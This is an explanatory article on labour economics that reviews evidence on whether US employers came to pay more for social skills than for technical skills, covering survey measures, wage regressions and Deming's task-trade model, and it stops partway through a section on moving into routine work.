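# Social Skills, Technical Skills and Technological Change in the Labour Market

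## What do economists mean by a skill, its return and its obsolescence?

Labour economists who study skills ask how much employers pay for the different things workers can do, and how technology changes those prices. Two studies of the United States have shaped recent discussion. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) reported that the ability to work with other people was associated with higher pay, and more strongly in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) reported that the skills listed in job advertisements change fastest in technical occupations, and that graduates in subjects such as computer science start with a pay advantage that shrinks as they get older. The two studies used largely different data and measured different things. Commentators often combine them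 to claim that social skills are gaining value while technical skills are losing it, but this claim is only as reliable as the measurements behind it.

Deming uses "social skills" to mean the ability to work with others, which involves coordinating, negotiating, persuading and reading people's reactions. Technical skills are knowledge of particular tools, software and methods, such as a programming language. Cognitive skill is general reasoning ability, which US researchers usually measure by a person's score on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test (AFQT), a test the military uses to screen recruits. Noncognitive skills are traits other than reasoning ability that affect earnings, such as conscientiousness and self-esteem. Many writers count social skills among these, but Deming treats them as a separate category.

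### The return to a skill

Economists treat skill as a form of human capital, which is any attribute that makes a person more productive at work. According to the theory, people invest in human capital by studying or training because employers pay more for productive workers. In their survey of the field, *Skills and human capital in the labor market*, Deming and Silliman (2025) estimate that human capital explains at least a third of the wage differences between workers in the same country.

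The standard way to put a price on it comes from Jacob Mincer, who in 1974 related earnings to schooling and experience:

ln(earnings) = α + β × years of schooling + f(experience) + ε

Here f is a flexible curve, and ε is the combined effect of everything the researcher has not measured. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, a β of 0.10 means that a person with one more year of schooling and the same experience earns about ten per cent more. Most estimates from around the world lie between five and fifteen per cent.

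To estimate the return to a skill instead, researchers add a skill score to the equation. Scores have no natural unit, so researchers rescale them to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average outscores about 84 per cent of people. The return is then the percentage difference in wages associated with a score one standard deviation higher, holding the other measured variables constant.

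The estimated return to a skill depends on what else is held constant, as one of Deming's estimates illustrates. Among Americans who were young in 1979, a person with social skills one standard deviation higher earned 10.7 per cent more an hour than someone of the same age, sex, race and region. When Deming added the AFQT score, a measure of cognitive skill, the figure fell to 5.5 per cent. The first estimate had included some of the pay associated with cognitive skill, because sociable people also tend to score somewhat better on the test. The correlation is about 0.26, and a standard deviation of cognitive skill goes with about 20.6 per cent higher wages. The product of these two figures is a little over 5 per cent, roughly the difference between the two estimates.

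### Why a return is not automatically a cause

The remaining 5.5 per cent still comes from comparing different people. People who differ in sociability may also differ in ways that no survey records, so the figure is not a forecast of what a shy worker would gain by becoming less shy.

The same problem affects estimates of the return to schooling. People who would have earned more anyway may also stay in school longer, which economists call ability bias. Some studies get round this by comparing people who had to stay in school for another year when the leaving age changed with people just too old to be affected. Others compare applicants who narrowly passed an admission threshold with those who narrowly failed. These studies also find a return of about ten per cent a year, which suggests that ability bias has little effect on the simpler estimates. Deming had no comparable experiment for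 sociability and relied on controlling for what the surveys had measured.

Measurement error also makes returns harder to estimate. Random noise in a skill score pulls its estimated return towards zero, so a crude measure of social skills makes them look less valuable than they are. Deming points out that the estimates may be too low for this reason. Noise in the AFQT score can have the opposite effect. If the test misses part of a person's reasoning ability, the estimated return to social skills may include some of the return to that missing part, because people who reason well also tend to have better social skills. It is hard to say which error is larger.

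Workers also choose their occupations, or employers choose the workers. If part of the reward for social skill is getting into a better-paid job, comparing sociable and unsociable people within the same job misses that part, and Deming warns against relying on such comparisons. An alternative is to follow the same worker from one occupation to another, so that everything permanent about the person cancels out. This works only if something other than the worker's own prospects, such as a shortage of openings, helps to decide who ends up in which occupation.

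The return to a skill is a price, so it depends on supply as well as demand. The number of graduates grew enormously in the second half of the twentieth century, which by itself should have lowered their pay relative to other workers, but in the United States their relative pay rose sharply in the 1980s. Economists concluded that demand for educated workers had grown even faster than supply. They usually called the cause skill-biased technological change, meaning technology that raises the value of skilled labour more than that of other labour.

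### The task approach

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) pointed out in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that this name describes a pattern without explaining it, and proposed looking at what computers actually do. They divided work into tasks. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine in this sense, and so is much of what bookkeepers and cashiers used to do. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down, even if people can do it effortlessly. Their examples included driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque. Machines can now do both, largely because they are trained on examples instead of following written rules, so the boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks shifts as technology changes.

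Computers replace people in routine tasks but tend to make them more productive in nonroutine ones, because nonroutine work relies on routine work that computers make cheaper. For example, a lawyer who can search past cases quickly and completely gives better advice. Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one raises the value of the other. As computing gets cheaper, employers should therefore want less routine labour and more problem-solving and complex communication. Autor and colleagues found this shift within industries, within occupations and at every level of education, and it was largest where computers spread fastest. They estimated that it could account for 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

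A routine task can be difficult. A complicated calculation demands strong reasoning, but it is routine because there is a known correct way to do it. A job can also remain after some of its tasks are automated. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, but they could not check a signature or make conversation.

The approach also helped to explain job polarisation, in which high-paid and low-paid occupations grow while clerical and other middle-paid jobs decline. It is less informative about skills themselves. Deming and Silliman object that the standard versions simply assume that workers with a middling education do the routine tasks, and that they rank all workers on a single scale of skill. Such a scale cannot describe someone who reasons well but works badly with others.

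### The puzzle after 2000

The number of high-paid jobs and the return to cognitive skill did not seem to rise after 2000, as they should have with the spread of computing if computers complement problem-solving. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand found that employment in occupations intensive in cognitive skill grew slowly in the 2000s, and that the slowdown began before the recession of 2008. Gonzalo Castex and Evgenia Dechter found that test scores predicted wages less strongly in the 2000s than in the 1980s. Deming similarly estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in cognitive skill was associated with wages about 20 per cent higher in the older generation and about 15 per cent higher in the younger.

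Beaudry and colleagues attributed the slowdown to a boom and bust in information technology, with firms needing fewer skilled people once they had installed the new systems. Another possibility was that computers had begun to replace skilled workers too. Deming looked at which high-skilled occupations had stalled. Between 2000 and 2012, the share of the US labour force in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) jobs fell by 0.12 percentage points, after rising by 1.33 points over the previous two decades. The share in all other managerial and professional occupations rose by 2.87 points, more than in the 1990s. The argument about social skills starts from the observation that the fastest-growing of these occupations included managers, nurses, teachers and lawyers, who spend much of their day dealing with people.

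Part of the puzzle may be a statistical artefact. Hellerstein, Luo and Urzúa (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Returns to Cognitive Skills Across Cohorts*, found in the same surveys that the spread of test scores had changed between the two generations, with more people in the younger one scoring very low. A regression fits one straight line to everybody, and the change gave low scorers more influence over its slope. Among white men, an extra point on the test was associated with wages about 0.68 per cent higher in the older generation and 0.46 per cent higher in the younger. When the researchers gave both generations the older one's spread of scores, this decline disappeared. Among white women, the original decline was small and not statistically significant, and the same adjustment made it somewhat larger.

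The measured return to cognitive skill did fall, but this does not show that employers came to value reasoning less. At least for white men, the fall may reflect who was in the sample at each skill level. The evidence that technical employment grew slowly does not rely on test scores, so this criticism does not apply to it.

### Where the evidence comes from

The wage estimates come from two National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, which interview the same people repeatedly for decades. NLSY79 follows a representative sample of Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979, and NLSY97 follows people aged 12 to 16 in 1997. Both record wages, occupations and AFQT scores. The two groups took the AFQT at different ages, the first on paper and the second on a computer, so researchers have to convert the scores to a common scale.

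Neither survey tested social skills. For NLSY79, Deming built a measure from how outgoing people said they were, how outgoing they remembered being at age six, how many clubs they joined in high school and whether they played sports there. NLSY97 has no questions on clubs or school sports, so he used two personality questions about extroversion. To compare the generations, he kept only the two questions on outgoingness from the older survey. Hellerstein and colleagues argue that the two surveys share no consistent measure of social skills at all, which is a serious reservation about any claim that the return has risen.

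Data on what occupations require come from a separate source, O*NET, a survey in which the US Department of Labor asks workers about the abilities and activities their jobs involve. Deming scored each occupation by averaging its ratings for coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. Occupations with high scores are social skill-intensive. The score describes the occupation rather than the individual worker, so a brusque nurse still works in a social skill-intensive occupation.

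The census and the annual American Community Survey record how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. Economists can combine these data with O*NET to measure whether social skill-intensive work is growing, but not whether workers have become better with people. Because Deming used the 1998 ratings throughout, his measure grows only when people move into occupations that require more social skill, and it does not capture changes in how social each job is.

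Online job advertisements fill that last gap. Deming and Noray used data from Burning Glass Technologies, a firm that gathered postings from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites and sorted their wording into about 15,000 distinct skills. The average advertisement lists nine skills. Comparing advertisements from 2007 and 2019 shows how requirements changed within the same occupation, and even for the same job at the same employer. The data cover professional work well, but they are thinner for jobs that need less education. An advertisement also records what an employer asked for, which may not be what the new recruit does.

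### Obsolescence and forgetting

A skill becomes obsolete when it loses its value in the labour market, even if the worker is still good at it. For example, someone may remember every command of a discontinued program, but employers no longer need that knowledge. Practice can restore a skill the worker has forgotten, but a worker whose skill is obsolete has to learn a different one.

Rosen (1975), in *Measuring the Obsolescence of Knowledge*, distinguished obsolescence from depreciation. Obsolescence is the loss of value over calendar time as new knowledge displaces old. Depreciation is the loss of value as a person ages and their health and mental capacity decline. It is the closest category to forgetting in Rosen's scheme, but it is broader. Obsolescence can also be purely relative. If schools teach each new class more than the last, older workers fall behind newcomers even though their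 own knowledge is as useful as before.

Telling these apart from pay is harder than it sounds. Suppose that workers lose a fraction δ of their skill each year through ageing, and that each new class leaves school with a fraction γ more knowledge than the class before. In any one year, a worker who graduated a year earlier than another will then have

(1 − δ) / (1 + γ)

times the other's skill. With ageing losses of 1 per cent and yearly improvements of 2 per cent, the ratio is about 0.97. Swap the two rates and it is still about 0.97. A snapshot of earnings by age cannot distinguish the cases, because everyone who is a year older also left school a year earlier.

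This simple model predicts that pay falls with age from the start of a career, but Rosen noted that pay rises for at least fifteen years after graduation. People keep learning at work, which hides what they lose. To estimate the loss, Rosen had to assume a particular pattern of learning and a constant yearly rate of loss, and even then the census data yielded only one combined rate for obsolescence and ageing. Giving a skill a half-life, the time in which it would lose half its value, also assumes a constant rate of loss.

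Job advertisements avoid part of the problem because they record employers' demand directly, whatever the applicants' age. If a piece of software appears in thousands of advertisements in 2007 and hardly any in 2019, Deming and Noray can count it as obsolete without looking at earnings. They still need earnings data to measure how much its users lost.

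## Did the US labour market come to pay more for social skills?

The job advertisements Deming and Noray studied go back only to 2007, so testing whether employers value social skills more than they did in 1980 requires older and rougher records. Deming used the census to see which occupations grew and what they paid, and used the two youth surveys to compare people of the same age in different decades.

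### How social is an occupation?

O*NET defines the four skills in its social module. Coordination means adjusting one's actions to other people's, and negotiation means bringing people together and trying to reconcile their differences. Persuasion means changing people's minds or behaviour. Social perceptiveness means noticing how others react and understanding why.

Workers rate the level of each skill that their job requires from 1 to 7, with examples to guide them. A 6 is not necessarily twice as much negotiation as a 3, so Deming converted each occupation's average rating into a percentile rank. An occupation at the 70th percentile requires more social skill than the jobs that 70 per cent of American workers held in 1980. He ranked occupations on maths in the same way, using ratings of mathematical reasoning, knowledge and problem-solving. He scored how routine each occupation was using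 two questions, on how automated the job is and how important it is to repeat the same activity.

Occupations with high social scores tend to have low routine scores. The correlation is −0.68, or −0.56 after controlling for ten other task measures. The decline of routine work and the growth of work requiring social skills are therefore largely the same movement of people between occupations. It is hard to tell from census data alone whether employers wanted workers who were good with others or simply had less repetitive work to offer.

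### Which jobs grew between 1980 and 2012?

Each scale is set so that the average worker in 1980 is at the 50th percentile. By 2012 the average for social skills had risen by 24 per cent, to about the 62nd percentile, and the average for maths had risen by about 11 per cent. Roughly nine-tenths of the rise in social skills came in the 1980s and 1990s, and the average grew by only about 2 per cent after 2000. The main change after 2000 was that the maths average stopped growing and then fell a little.

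Jobs that require a lot of maths often require social skills too, so the growth of jobs that need social skills might only mean that jobs were becoming more demanding in general. To test this, Deming split occupations into four groups at the medians of the maths and social skill scales. Between 1980 and 2012, the share of US employment in occupations above the median on both scales rose by 7.2 percentage points. The share in occupations with high social but low maths scores rose by 4.6 points, which brings the total gain for social skill-intensive occupations to 11.8 points. The share in occupations with high maths but low social scores, including many STEM jobs, fell by 3.3 points. Splitting the scales at other points gave the same basic pattern.

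Employment shares add up to 100 per cent, so occupations low on both scales must have lost about 8.5 points. Most of the increase in social occupations' share therefore came from work that required little of either skill. The share of technical work also fell, but by much less.

A shortage of engineers and programmers does not seem to explain the decline in technical jobs. A shortage should push up pay, but Deming found little wage growth in occupations with high maths but low social scores. Their median hourly wages rose by only 5.9 per cent after inflation over the 32 years, or less than 0.2 per cent a year, compared with about 26 per cent in occupations that scored high on both.

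Employment and pay both rose in social occupations, which supports the claim that demand for social skills grew. If more people had simply become willing or able to do these jobs, employment would have risen but pay should have fallen behind. Both grew in low-paid as well as high-paid social occupations, so the trend is not confined to the professions.

### Do managers, nurses and teachers account for the growth?

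Management, health care and education are large fields with high social scores, and each can grow for reasons other than employers' demand for social skills. An ageing population, for example, needs more nurses. *Appendix materials for “The Growing Importance of Social Skills”* (Deming, 2017) includes a check on this, but the results are less clear-cut than the summary in the main article.

To check this, Deming divided the workforce into about 57,000 cells, each holding people of one sex and one level of education in one occupation and industry. He then estimated whether, among cells that started at the same size, those in more social occupations had more workers in 2012. Because he compared only people of the same sex and education within the same industry, the shift from factories to services and the growing number of graduates cannot produce the result by themselves.

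With only the maths and social scores in the equation, an occupation that scored ten percentiles higher on social skill had about 6 per cent more employment in 2012 than another of the same size in 1980. When Deming added other task scores and let the effect of social skill vary with maths, the coefficient on social skill fell to almost zero. That coefficient now applies only to occupations at the very bottom of the maths scale, so the fall weakens the first result less than it seems to. The added scores also include how much a job requires contact with people and how much it involves coordinating others. Both are closely related to the social score, which leaves little independent variation from which to estimate its separate effect.

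Deming then repeated the estimate for 2000 to 2012 without managers, health workers and educators. Among the remaining occupations, the more social ones grew faster, except at the bottom of the maths scale. Ten extra percentiles of social intensity were associated with an estimated 3 per cent more employment in an occupation of average maths intensity, and about 13 per cent more in one at the top. Deming concludes in the article that social jobs grew even without the three excluded fields, while granting that those fields were important drivers. The appendix supports the narrower claim that, outside these fields, the extra employment growth came in jobs combining social skills with maths.

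The result for pay does not depend on the combination. With the three fields left out, among cells with the same wage in 2000, ten extra percentiles of social intensity went with wages 5 to 6 per cent higher in 2012. But this estimate does not measure wage growth alone. Deming's similar estimates for separate periods are about 5 per cent for the 1980s, 4 per cent for the 1990s and 5 per cent for 2000 to 2012. If they measured only growth, the estimate for the whole 32 years should be around 14 per cent, but it is also about 5 per cent. A likely reason is that median wages in small cells are noisy, so a cell's recorded wage in 2000 is an imperfect guide to what the job normally paid, and the social score may partly reflect that social jobs already paid well. The comparison between 26 and 5.9 per cent does not have this problem, but it does not account for changes in who did the jobs.

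### Two generations at the same age

Social occupations may pay better because they require something other than social skills, such as judgement or a licence to practise. Deming therefore compared people aged 25 to 33 in the two youth surveys. Most of the wage records for the earlier group, from NLSY79, date from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Those for the later group, from NLSY97, date from 2004 to 2012.

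He combined the two groups and estimated an equation that, with one skill shown instead of several, has this form:

outcome = α + β × skill + γ × (skill × younger group) + controls

The last skill term is zero for people in the older group, so β is the return to the skill in their generation. The return in the younger generation is β + γ, so γ is the change between the two. The controls are age, year, sex, race, region and whether the person lived in a city. The outcome is either the hourly wage or whether the person worked full-time, which about 85 per cent did.

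| Difference that goes with | NLSY79, ages 25–33 | NLSY97, ages 25–33 |
|---|---|---|
| Social skill one standard deviation higher: full-time work | +0.7 points | +3.0 points |
| Cognitive skill one standard deviation higher: full-time work | +6.8 points | +7.6 points |
| Social skill one standard deviation higher: hourly wage | +2.0% | +3.7% |
| Cognitive skill one standard deviation higher: hourly wage | +20.3% | +15.1% |
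| Same worker moving to a job 10 percentiles more social: hourly wage | about 0 | about +2.1% |

The clearest change is in employment. Social skill hardly predicted full-time work in the older generation, but the link was more than four times as strong in the younger one. The increase was 2.3 percentage points, with a margin of sampling error from about 1.5 to 3.1, so chance is a poor explanation. Controlling for years of education and noncognitive skills reduces the increase only slightly, to 1.9 points. The increase is a little larger among men, which suggests that women's changing role in the labour market did not cause it.

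The later years include the recession that began in December 2007. The equation accounts for the general fall in employment, but not for the possibility that employers are choosier about personality when jobs are scarce. Part of the increase could therefore be a temporary effect of scarce jobs rather than a lasting trend.

The evidence on wages is weaker. The return to social skill rose by 1.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the data are compatible with almost no rise and with one of more than three points. Deming argues that 1.7 is probably too low because the wage comparison leaves out people without full-time work. If less sociable people increasingly had trouble getting such work, those who did get it may have been unusually capable in other ways, and comparing them with more sociable workers would understate the value of social skill. This is plausible, but it depends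 on an assumption about the people left out that the surveys cannot confirm.

The wage return to social skill rose from about a tenth of the return to cognitive skill to about a quarter, so it was still much smaller. Some of the remaining gap is due to measurement, since the AFQT is a proper test and the social score comes from two questions. Still, there is no evidence in these figures that employers now pay more for being sociable than for reasoning well. The fall in the cognitive return from 20.3 to 15.1 per cent is weak evidence that social skills were replacing cognitive ones, because it is open to Hellerstein and colleagues' objection about the changing spread of test scores.

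### Moving to a more social job

Deming also followed individual workers from job to job, which removes the effect of their permanent traits. In the older generation, a worker aged 25 to 33 who moved to an occupation ten percentiles more social earned no more than before. In the younger generation, the same move was associated with a pay gain of about 2.1 per cent. The gain from moving to a more maths-intensive occupation roughly halved between the generations, from about 1.7 per cent.

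Jobs that require social skills often require maths too, so Deming also estimated the two effects jointly. In these estimates, moving to a more social job with the same maths content was associated with about 1 per cent lower pay in the older generation and about 1.6 per cent higher pay in the younger. This is the best evidence in the surveys that pay shifted towards more social jobs, and it does not use the self-reported sociability scores.

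It is therefore evidence about jobs. If employers were paying for the skill itself, sociable people should gain more from such moves than shy people, and the difference should have grown over time. The estimates point that way but are imprecise. In the simplest version, the extra gain for sociable workers in the younger generation is just short of statistical significance even at the lenient 10 per cent level. The extra gain is clearer when the equation also allows for maths, though the increase since the older generation is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

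Age also complicates the comparison. When Deming included the older generation's later careers, its members did gain from moving into jobs that required more social skills. The return to such moves may have risen during the 1990s and 2000s, when this generation was in its thirties and forties, or such moves may always have paid better later in a career. A survey that follows a single generation cannot separate these explanations, because its members all grow older as the years pass.

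### Outgoing, or good with other people?

All the estimates that use individuals' social skills depend on a few self-ratings. In the older survey, people rated themselves, as they were then and as children, on a four-point scale from extremely shy to extremely outgoing. In the newer survey, they rated from 1 to 7 how well the pairs "extraverted, enthusiastic" and "reserved, quiet" described them, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Questionnaire Public Report* (2012).

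These are questions about extroversion. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024) quotes a standard psychological definition of extroversion as an orientation towards the outer world of people and things, marked by sociability and positive feeling. An extrovert can still negotiate badly or fail to notice that a colleague is annoyed. Deming acknowledges that validated tests of social skill exist and that neither survey used one. He defends using extroversion instead because it correlates with measured social and emotional intelligence. That correlation makes it a usable proxy, but outgoing people may earn more partly because of their confidence or self-promotion rather than their ability to work with others.

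The estimates also depend heavily on the questions and age range used. For the older generation, Deming had a fuller score that included school clubs and sports. With cognitive skill held constant, he estimated the return to social skill at about 5 per cent using that score and workers of all ages, but at 2.0 per cent using two questions and workers aged 25 to 33. The gap of about three percentage points is nearly twice the increase he found between the generations.

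The timing of the survey questions also matters. Deming says the older group was asked about shyness in 1981 and treats the answers as a measure of skill before people entered the labour market. According to the National Longitudinal Surveys' *Attitudes & Expectations* guide, the year was 1985, when the group was about 20 to 28 and many had jobs. The younger group answered in the survey's twelfth round, around 2008, according to the *Attitudes & Noncognitive Skills Measures* guide. This was halfway through the years in which their wages were measured. A good job may make people feel more outgoing and describe themselves that way, which would inflate the return more in the younger generation than in the older.

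Noise in the older score, half of which relies on people's memories of being six, would also exaggerate the increase. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. For standardised scores, and leaving the other variables aside, the measured return equals the true return multiplied by the square root of the reliability. The older generation's wage return was 2.0 / 3.7, or 54 per cent, of the younger generation's, and 0.54 squared is about 0.29. Noise could therefore create the whole increase in the wage return only if the older score were less than a third as reliable as the younger one. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference in reliability could account for part of the rise. For full-time work the same calculation gives about 0.05, so noise cannot plausibly explain most of that increase.

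In the sixth round of the younger survey, people described how cooperative, flexible and agreeable they were. These traits are closer to working with others than extroversion is, but the older survey has no matching questions from its members' youth. A better comparison may still be possible, because in 2014 the older group answered the same ten-item personality inventory as the younger one, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys guide. But they were then about 49 to 57 years old, and three decades of work may have changed how they saw themselves.

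### Did other traits gain value too?

Deming's estimates do not show that the return to social skills rose more than the return to other personal traits, as it should have if employers had come to value social skills in particular. The link between noncognitive skills and full-time work also strengthened, from 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points for each standard deviation. In the wage equation that includes every skill and years of education, the return to noncognitive skills rose from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent and the return to social skills from 1.1 to 2.7 per cent. Both increases are 1.6 percentage points, although the noncognitive one is less certain statistically.

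The noncognitive measures differ even more between the surveys. For the older generation, Deming averaged a self-esteem scale with the Rotter scale, which measures how far people believe they control their own lives. For the younger generation, he used two questions on conscientiousness. The Rotter answers are very noisy. The scale's four items agree poorly with one another, with an internal consistency of only 0.36 out of a maximum of 1, according to the National Longitudinal Surveys guide. The estimated return to noncognitive skills may therefore have risen only because Deming measured a different trait for the younger generation, or because the later measure was less noisy.

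This makes it hard to use noncognitive skills as a check on the main result. Employers may have come to reward a wider range of personal traits, including sociability, or the later survey may have measured personality better. Either would produce the pattern in the data and make the finding less specific to social skills than the study's title suggests.

### The missing complementarity

In the older survey, using the fuller social score and workers of all ages, Deming found that cognitive and social skills are complements, as his model of teamwork predicts. This result does not appear in the comparison between generations, which uses the two-question score and people aged 25 to 33. There, the extra wage for having both skills is close to zero in both generations. For full-time work the pattern is reversed, with social skill making slightly more difference to people with low test scores.

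Deming attributes the missing wage result to the restrictions the comparison requires. In the older survey, limiting the sample to ages 25 to 33 makes the complementarity about 30 per cent smaller, and dropping clubs and sports from the score makes it about 50 per cent smaller. He originally estimated that the return to social skill was 1.9 percentage points higher for a person one standard deviation above average in cognitive skill. If the two reductions multiply, the expected figure is 1.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.7 points. The actual estimate for the older generation is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.4. His explanation fits the numbers well, and it implies that this comparison was not sensitive enough to detect complementarity of the size he had found.

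The comparison is also too blunt to show that complementarity between cognitive and social skills grew, and the estimated change is slightly negative. Deming cites a 2014 study by Catherine Weinberger that did find growth, using different data on two generations of young men. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) used the same two youth surveys as Deming and found that the rise in the return to social skills was concentrated among college-educated workers. That would fit a growing reward for having both skills if education stands in for cognitive skill. Deming's own evidence for growth comes from census data, in which occupations requiring both maths and social skills grew most as a share of employment.

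## Why would technology raise the value of social skills?

Deming argues that social skills make it easier for people to divide work, and that computers have left people with the kind of work that benefits most from being divided. His mathematical model treats teamwork like trade between countries and predicts who should earn more and in which jobs. He tested several of these predictions on NLSY79, the older of the two youth surveys.

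### Teamwork as trade

Suppose two consultants each have a report to produce. One is quicker at analysing data and the other at writing. If they work alone, each spends time on a task they do slowly. They could get more done by splitting the work, but they would have to explain to each other what they need, and some of the work would come back wrong. Whether splitting the work helps depends on how much their strengths differ and how much time they lose to explaining and fixing mistakes.

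David Ricardo explained trade between countries in the same way in the nineteenth century, and Deming calls his version task trade. In 1992, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy weighed the gains from specialisation against the costs of coordination, but they treated those costs as a feature of an industry or economy, while Deming lets them vary from person to person. *Becker Meets Ricardo* (McCann, Shi and colleagues, 2012) also gave people with more social skills a lower cost of coordinating. Deming describes a later version of that model in which a manager specialises entirely in communication. His own model has no communication tasks and treats talking purely as a cost, so if two people have the same output, the one who spends more time in meetings has less social skill.

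The model has three main ingredients. The first is cognitive skill, A. A worker's output on task i is

output on task i = A × α(i) × time spent on it

Here α(i) is the worker's particular aptitude for that task. A is the same for every task, so it sets the worker's average productivity. A job needs all its tasks, and total output is the geometric average of the output from each task, so doing one task very well only partly makes up for doing another badly.

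In the model, social skill is a number S between 0 and 1. When two workers trade tasks, only a share S* = S₁ × S₂ of the work is usable. Economists call the loss an iceberg cost, by analogy with ice melting in transit. Workers lose nothing on tasks they do for themselves.

The last ingredient, θ (theta), describes how much the workers' relative strengths vary across tasks. Line up the tasks from the one at which worker 1 has the greatest relative advantage (i = 0) to the one at which worker 2 does (i = 1). Worker 1's productivity relative to worker 2's is then

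γ(i) = (A₁ / A₂) × exp(θ(1 − 2i))

If θ is zero, the more able worker is better at every task by the same ratio, and neither worker gains from trading tasks. As θ rises, each worker is far better than the other at some tasks.

### Which tasks change hands?

Two workers of equal ability earn the same wage. Worker 1 gains from handing over a task only if γ(i) is below S*, so that worker 2's advantage outweighs the loss, and worker 2 gains only if γ(i) is above 1/S*. Between these limits, neither has a large enough advantage, so both do the task for themselves.

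The logarithm of γ(i) falls evenly from θ to −θ, a range of 2θ. The band without trade runs from −ln(S*) down to ln(S*), so its width is −2 ln(S*). Dividing the second by the first gives

share of tasks not traded = −ln(S*) / θ

The formula also holds for workers of unequal ability, as long as they trade in both directions. If the result is 1 or more, the workers are better off working separately.

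Now let S* be 2/3, so that a third of the work is lost whenever a task passes from one worker to the other. An exchange is then worthwhile only if one worker is at least one and a half times as productive as the other. The table compares a job whose tasks are fairly uniform (θ = 1) with one whose tasks are more varied (θ = 2).

| Two equally able workers, S* = 2/3 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity ratio in the most one-sided task | 2.7 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
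| Share of tasks not traded | 41% | 20% |
| Extra output compared with working alone | 9% | 37% |
| Extra output if exchange cost nothing | 28% | 65% |
| Extra output from a 1% rise in S* | 0.30% | 0.40% |

The output figures are calculated from s, the share of tasks that each worker gets from the other, which is half of everything traded. This share is about 0.30 in the first job and 0.40 in the second. Deming's expression for output relative to working alone simplifies to exp(θs²), which gives 1.09 and 1.37. The last row equals s because, when exchange becomes 1 per cent more efficient, a worker receives 1 per cent more of the tasks that come from the other person, and those tasks make up a share s of the job.

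Social skills are worth more in varied work, because workers exchange more tasks with each other. They also add more to the pay of able workers, who have more to exchange.

In the model, S* is the product of both workers' social skills, so if worker 1 gets better at cooperating, both workers' output rises by the same percentage. Each worker's wage equals the value of their own output, so worker 1's pay reflects only half of the improvement. If real workplaces are at all like this, wage surveys will understate how much sociable people contribute.

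### Where technology comes in

Technology enters Deming's model indirectly, through θ, which he interprets as the share of tasks that have no single best approach. When a task has one established method, workers who follow it should get similar results, so they gain little by trading tasks. Computers take over this routine work first. The remaining work is more varied, and workers gain more by passing each problem to whoever is best suited to it. Deming adds that computers were very poor at human interaction, which was truer in 2017 than it is now.

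The return to social skill should rise as people move into less routine occupations, and also as each occupation becomes less routine. Deming could not measure the change within occupations, but he cites research finding that firms that computerised tended to replace narrow job descriptions with job rotation and team problem-solving. For example, Ann Bartel, Casey Ichniowski and Kathryn Shaw found that valve manufacturers that invested in machines to automate routine steps were more likely to set up problem-solving teams.

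The link between θ and routine work is the weak point. No data set records how much workers' relative productivity varies from task to task, so Deming uses the routineness of an occupation as a stand-in. But assembly-line work is both routine and highly specialised, and it needs little social skill because the engineers who designed the line have already decided who does what. The model leaves out this kind of coordination, since its workers arrange every exchange between themselves.

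Under the same formulas, technology can also raise the value of social skills without changing the work itself. Suppose that email and shared documents make exchange more efficient for everybody, raising S* from 2/3 to 0.8. With θ at 1, the extra output from a further 1 per cent rise in S* goes from 0.30 to 0.39 per cent, almost as much as if θ had doubled. A rising return to social skills would therefore be consistent with either explanation. This assumes that the new tools help everyone in the same proportion. If they mainly helped people with weak social skills, they would reduce the advantage of having strong ones.

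### Do wages fit the model?

The model's simplest prediction is that workers with more of either skill earn more, and they do. In NLSY79, Deming found an overall return of 5.5 per cent to social skill, and the return was positive among men and women, white and nonwhite workers, and people with and without some college education. The model requires this result, but almost any other account of why sociable people do well would predict it too.

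Complementarity between cognitive and social skills looks like a sharper test. Deming added the product of the two skill scores to the wage equation, and its coefficient was 0.019. This is the 1.9-point difference in the return to social skills between people with average and higher cognitive skill.

In the model, output is proportional to A, so better cooperation raises everyone's output by the same percentage, whatever their cognitive skill. This makes the two skills complements in dollars but, as Deming acknowledges in a footnote, not in the logarithm of wages, which the main equation uses. The dollar estimates show the predicted pattern. One standard deviation more social skill was associated with about $1.20 more an hour at an average test score and $2.25 more at one standard deviation above it. But two skills that each added a fixed percentage to pay would also show some complementarity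 in dollars, because the same percentage of a higher wage is more money. The dollar result is therefore weak evidence for task trade in particular, and the percentage result needs some further explanation because the model does not predict it.

Deming also considered whether the cognitive and social skill scores might be noisy measures of a single ability. If they were, the product of cognitive and noncognitive skill should also have a positive coefficient. Its coefficient was 0.008, compared with 0.017 for the product of cognitive and social skill in the same equation, and fell to 0.001 when he controlled for education. This counts against a single ability, though not decisively, since each estimate has a standard error of 0.006. Controlling for education also reduced the coefficient for cognitive and social skill to about 0.010, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

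The percentage result was also weak or absent in several groups. The coefficient was 0.032 among men and 0.004 among women, and 0.021 among people with some college education but about zero among those without. It was positive among white workers and slightly negative, though not statistically significant, among nonwhite workers. The model does not explain these differences.

Sociable people should also end up in less routine work, where their skill is worth more. Among people with similar education and test scores in the same industry, those with one standard deviation more social skill worked in occupations that were 1.9 percentiles less routine and 2.1 percentiles more social. When Deming compared occupations with similar cognitive demands, workers in the more routine ones had higher cognitive skill and lower social skill, which fits the picture of an able programmer who prefers to work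 alone. These results are in the predicted direction, but differences of about two percentiles are small. Noise in the social score probably makes them look smaller than they are.

### Moving into routine work

The model predicts that workers will earn more when they move into a less routine occupation, and that sociable workers will gain most. Deming compared the same people's wages in different occupations and found the opposite of the first prediction: moving to an occupation ten percentiles more routine was associated with about 1.4 per cent higher pay.

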